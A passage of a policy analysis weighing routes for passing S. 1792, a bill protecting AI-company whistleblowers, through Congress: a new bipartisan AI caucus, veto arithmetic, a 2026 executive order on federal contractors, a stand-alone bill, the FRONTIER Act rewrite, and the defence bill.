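### A new caucus and planned investigations

In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia chair it with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and it has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, drawing on contacts in industry and government.

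A caucus cannot approve a bill, but this one could find cosponsors for the whistleblower protections outside the committees that have ignored them. It also has a practical reason to support the protections, because its members will struggle to find out what caused an incident if the people who know are afraid to tell them.

Jeffries has not ruled out a select committee on AI, though some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership contest to Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. A special committee could hold hearings on AI whistleblowers, but the bill would still have to go through the labour committees unless the House or Senate gave the special committee power over legislation.

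Democrats also plan to investigate whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Employees could be important witnesses, and S. 1792 would protect those who testified about dangers or legal violations. But the investigations could weaken Republican support for the bill, because many will concern the Trump administration and its ties to technology companies. If whistleblowers mainly embarrass the President, some Republicans may start to see protecting them as a Democratic cause. A prominent Republican sponsor such as Grassley would make that less likely.

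### The President's position

President Trump opposes AI regulation, Roll Call reported in September, but it is unclear how he would view an employment bill like S. 1792. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. With all members voting and every Democrat in favour, that would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

The president might dislike a law that helps company employees talk to Congress, judging by an executive order he signed on 20 November. The order requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold any information that the White House or an agency says is privileged. A contractor that disobeys could lose its contract, as National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for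 Federal Contractors* (2026) explains.

The order does not mention employees or change the laws that protect contractors' employees. But if an engineer told a Senate committee about a dangerous model her company had built for a federal agency, the committee might ask the company for documents, and the company would then have to alert the White House. Managers might blame the engineer for the trouble that followed. If they punished her, S. 1792 would give her a remedy, provided her report met the bill's conditions. This is one reason the administration might see the bill as helping congressional investigators.

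### Passing a stand-alone bill

Reintroducing S. 1792 as a separate bill would keep it out of the arguments over state law and safety rules. In the Senate, it would still need the HELP Committee's approval, or a way to bypass the committee, and then unanimous consent or 60 votes. In the House, the Education and Workforce Committee would normally consider it, and party leaders could then bring it to a vote under ordinary rules, which require only a majority.

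The election has made passage easier in the House, where Democrats could pass the bill without Republican votes. It has helped less in the Senate, where the new chair of HELP could also fail to act on the bill. Cruz will probably lose the chair of the Commerce Committee to Maria Cantwell (The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026)), but he could object to a bill just as easily from the minority.

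The sponsors could probably improve the bill's chances most by recruiting several HELP Committee members from both parties before they reintroduce it. They should also find out who objected in September and why, since a small change to the text might resolve the objection.

### Joining a larger AI law

A national AI law might get far more attention from party leaders than a separate employment bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

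Nothing in that account suggests that Trahan has restored the whistleblower protections missing from the original bill. A rewrite would be a good opportunity to add them, because she supported them in the earlier discussion draft. The House would probably have to send the provision to its labour committee as well, but Democrats will chair all the committees involved next year.

The House could pass the bill without Obernolte, but that would make it harder to pass in the Senate. At least four Republican senators would have to accept the federal safety duties, and some would probably want stronger limits on state law in return. Democrats could then have to choose between protecting whistleblowers nationally and preserving state rules on AI. The President could also veto the whole bill because of its rules for companies, even if he did not object to the ban on retaliation.

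Democrats and Republicans agree on some parts of a framework. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large AI developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. In September, Obernolte hoped the House could combine the separate AI bills and vote on them in December. If Congress instead passes only the provisions everyone accepts, whistleblower protection could be among them, but only if its supporters get it into the text before the final negotiations.

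### Attaching it to a must-pass bill

If this year's defence bill becomes law without the whistleblower protections, the sponsors could try to add them to next year's. The leaders of the Armed Services and labour committees would again have to agree. Adam Smith is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee.

The defence bill has become a less dependable way to pass other legislation. Only six House Democrats voted for this year's bill and 205 voted against it, according to *Scalise's Summer Update* (2026) from House Majority Leader Steve Scalise's office. If Democrats were in control, Republicans could object to its spending or policies instead.

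Negotiators are also wary of anything that could lose them votes. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that in 2025 they dropped the limits on state AI laws after John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure controversial. The whistleblower protections are less divisive, and it is reasonable to include them in a defence bill because they are linked to model theft. A narrower version for companies that supply AI to the armed forces would fit better, because it could extend the existing law for defence contractors. But it would leave out employees of AI companies with no military work, including some who might discover the same dangers.
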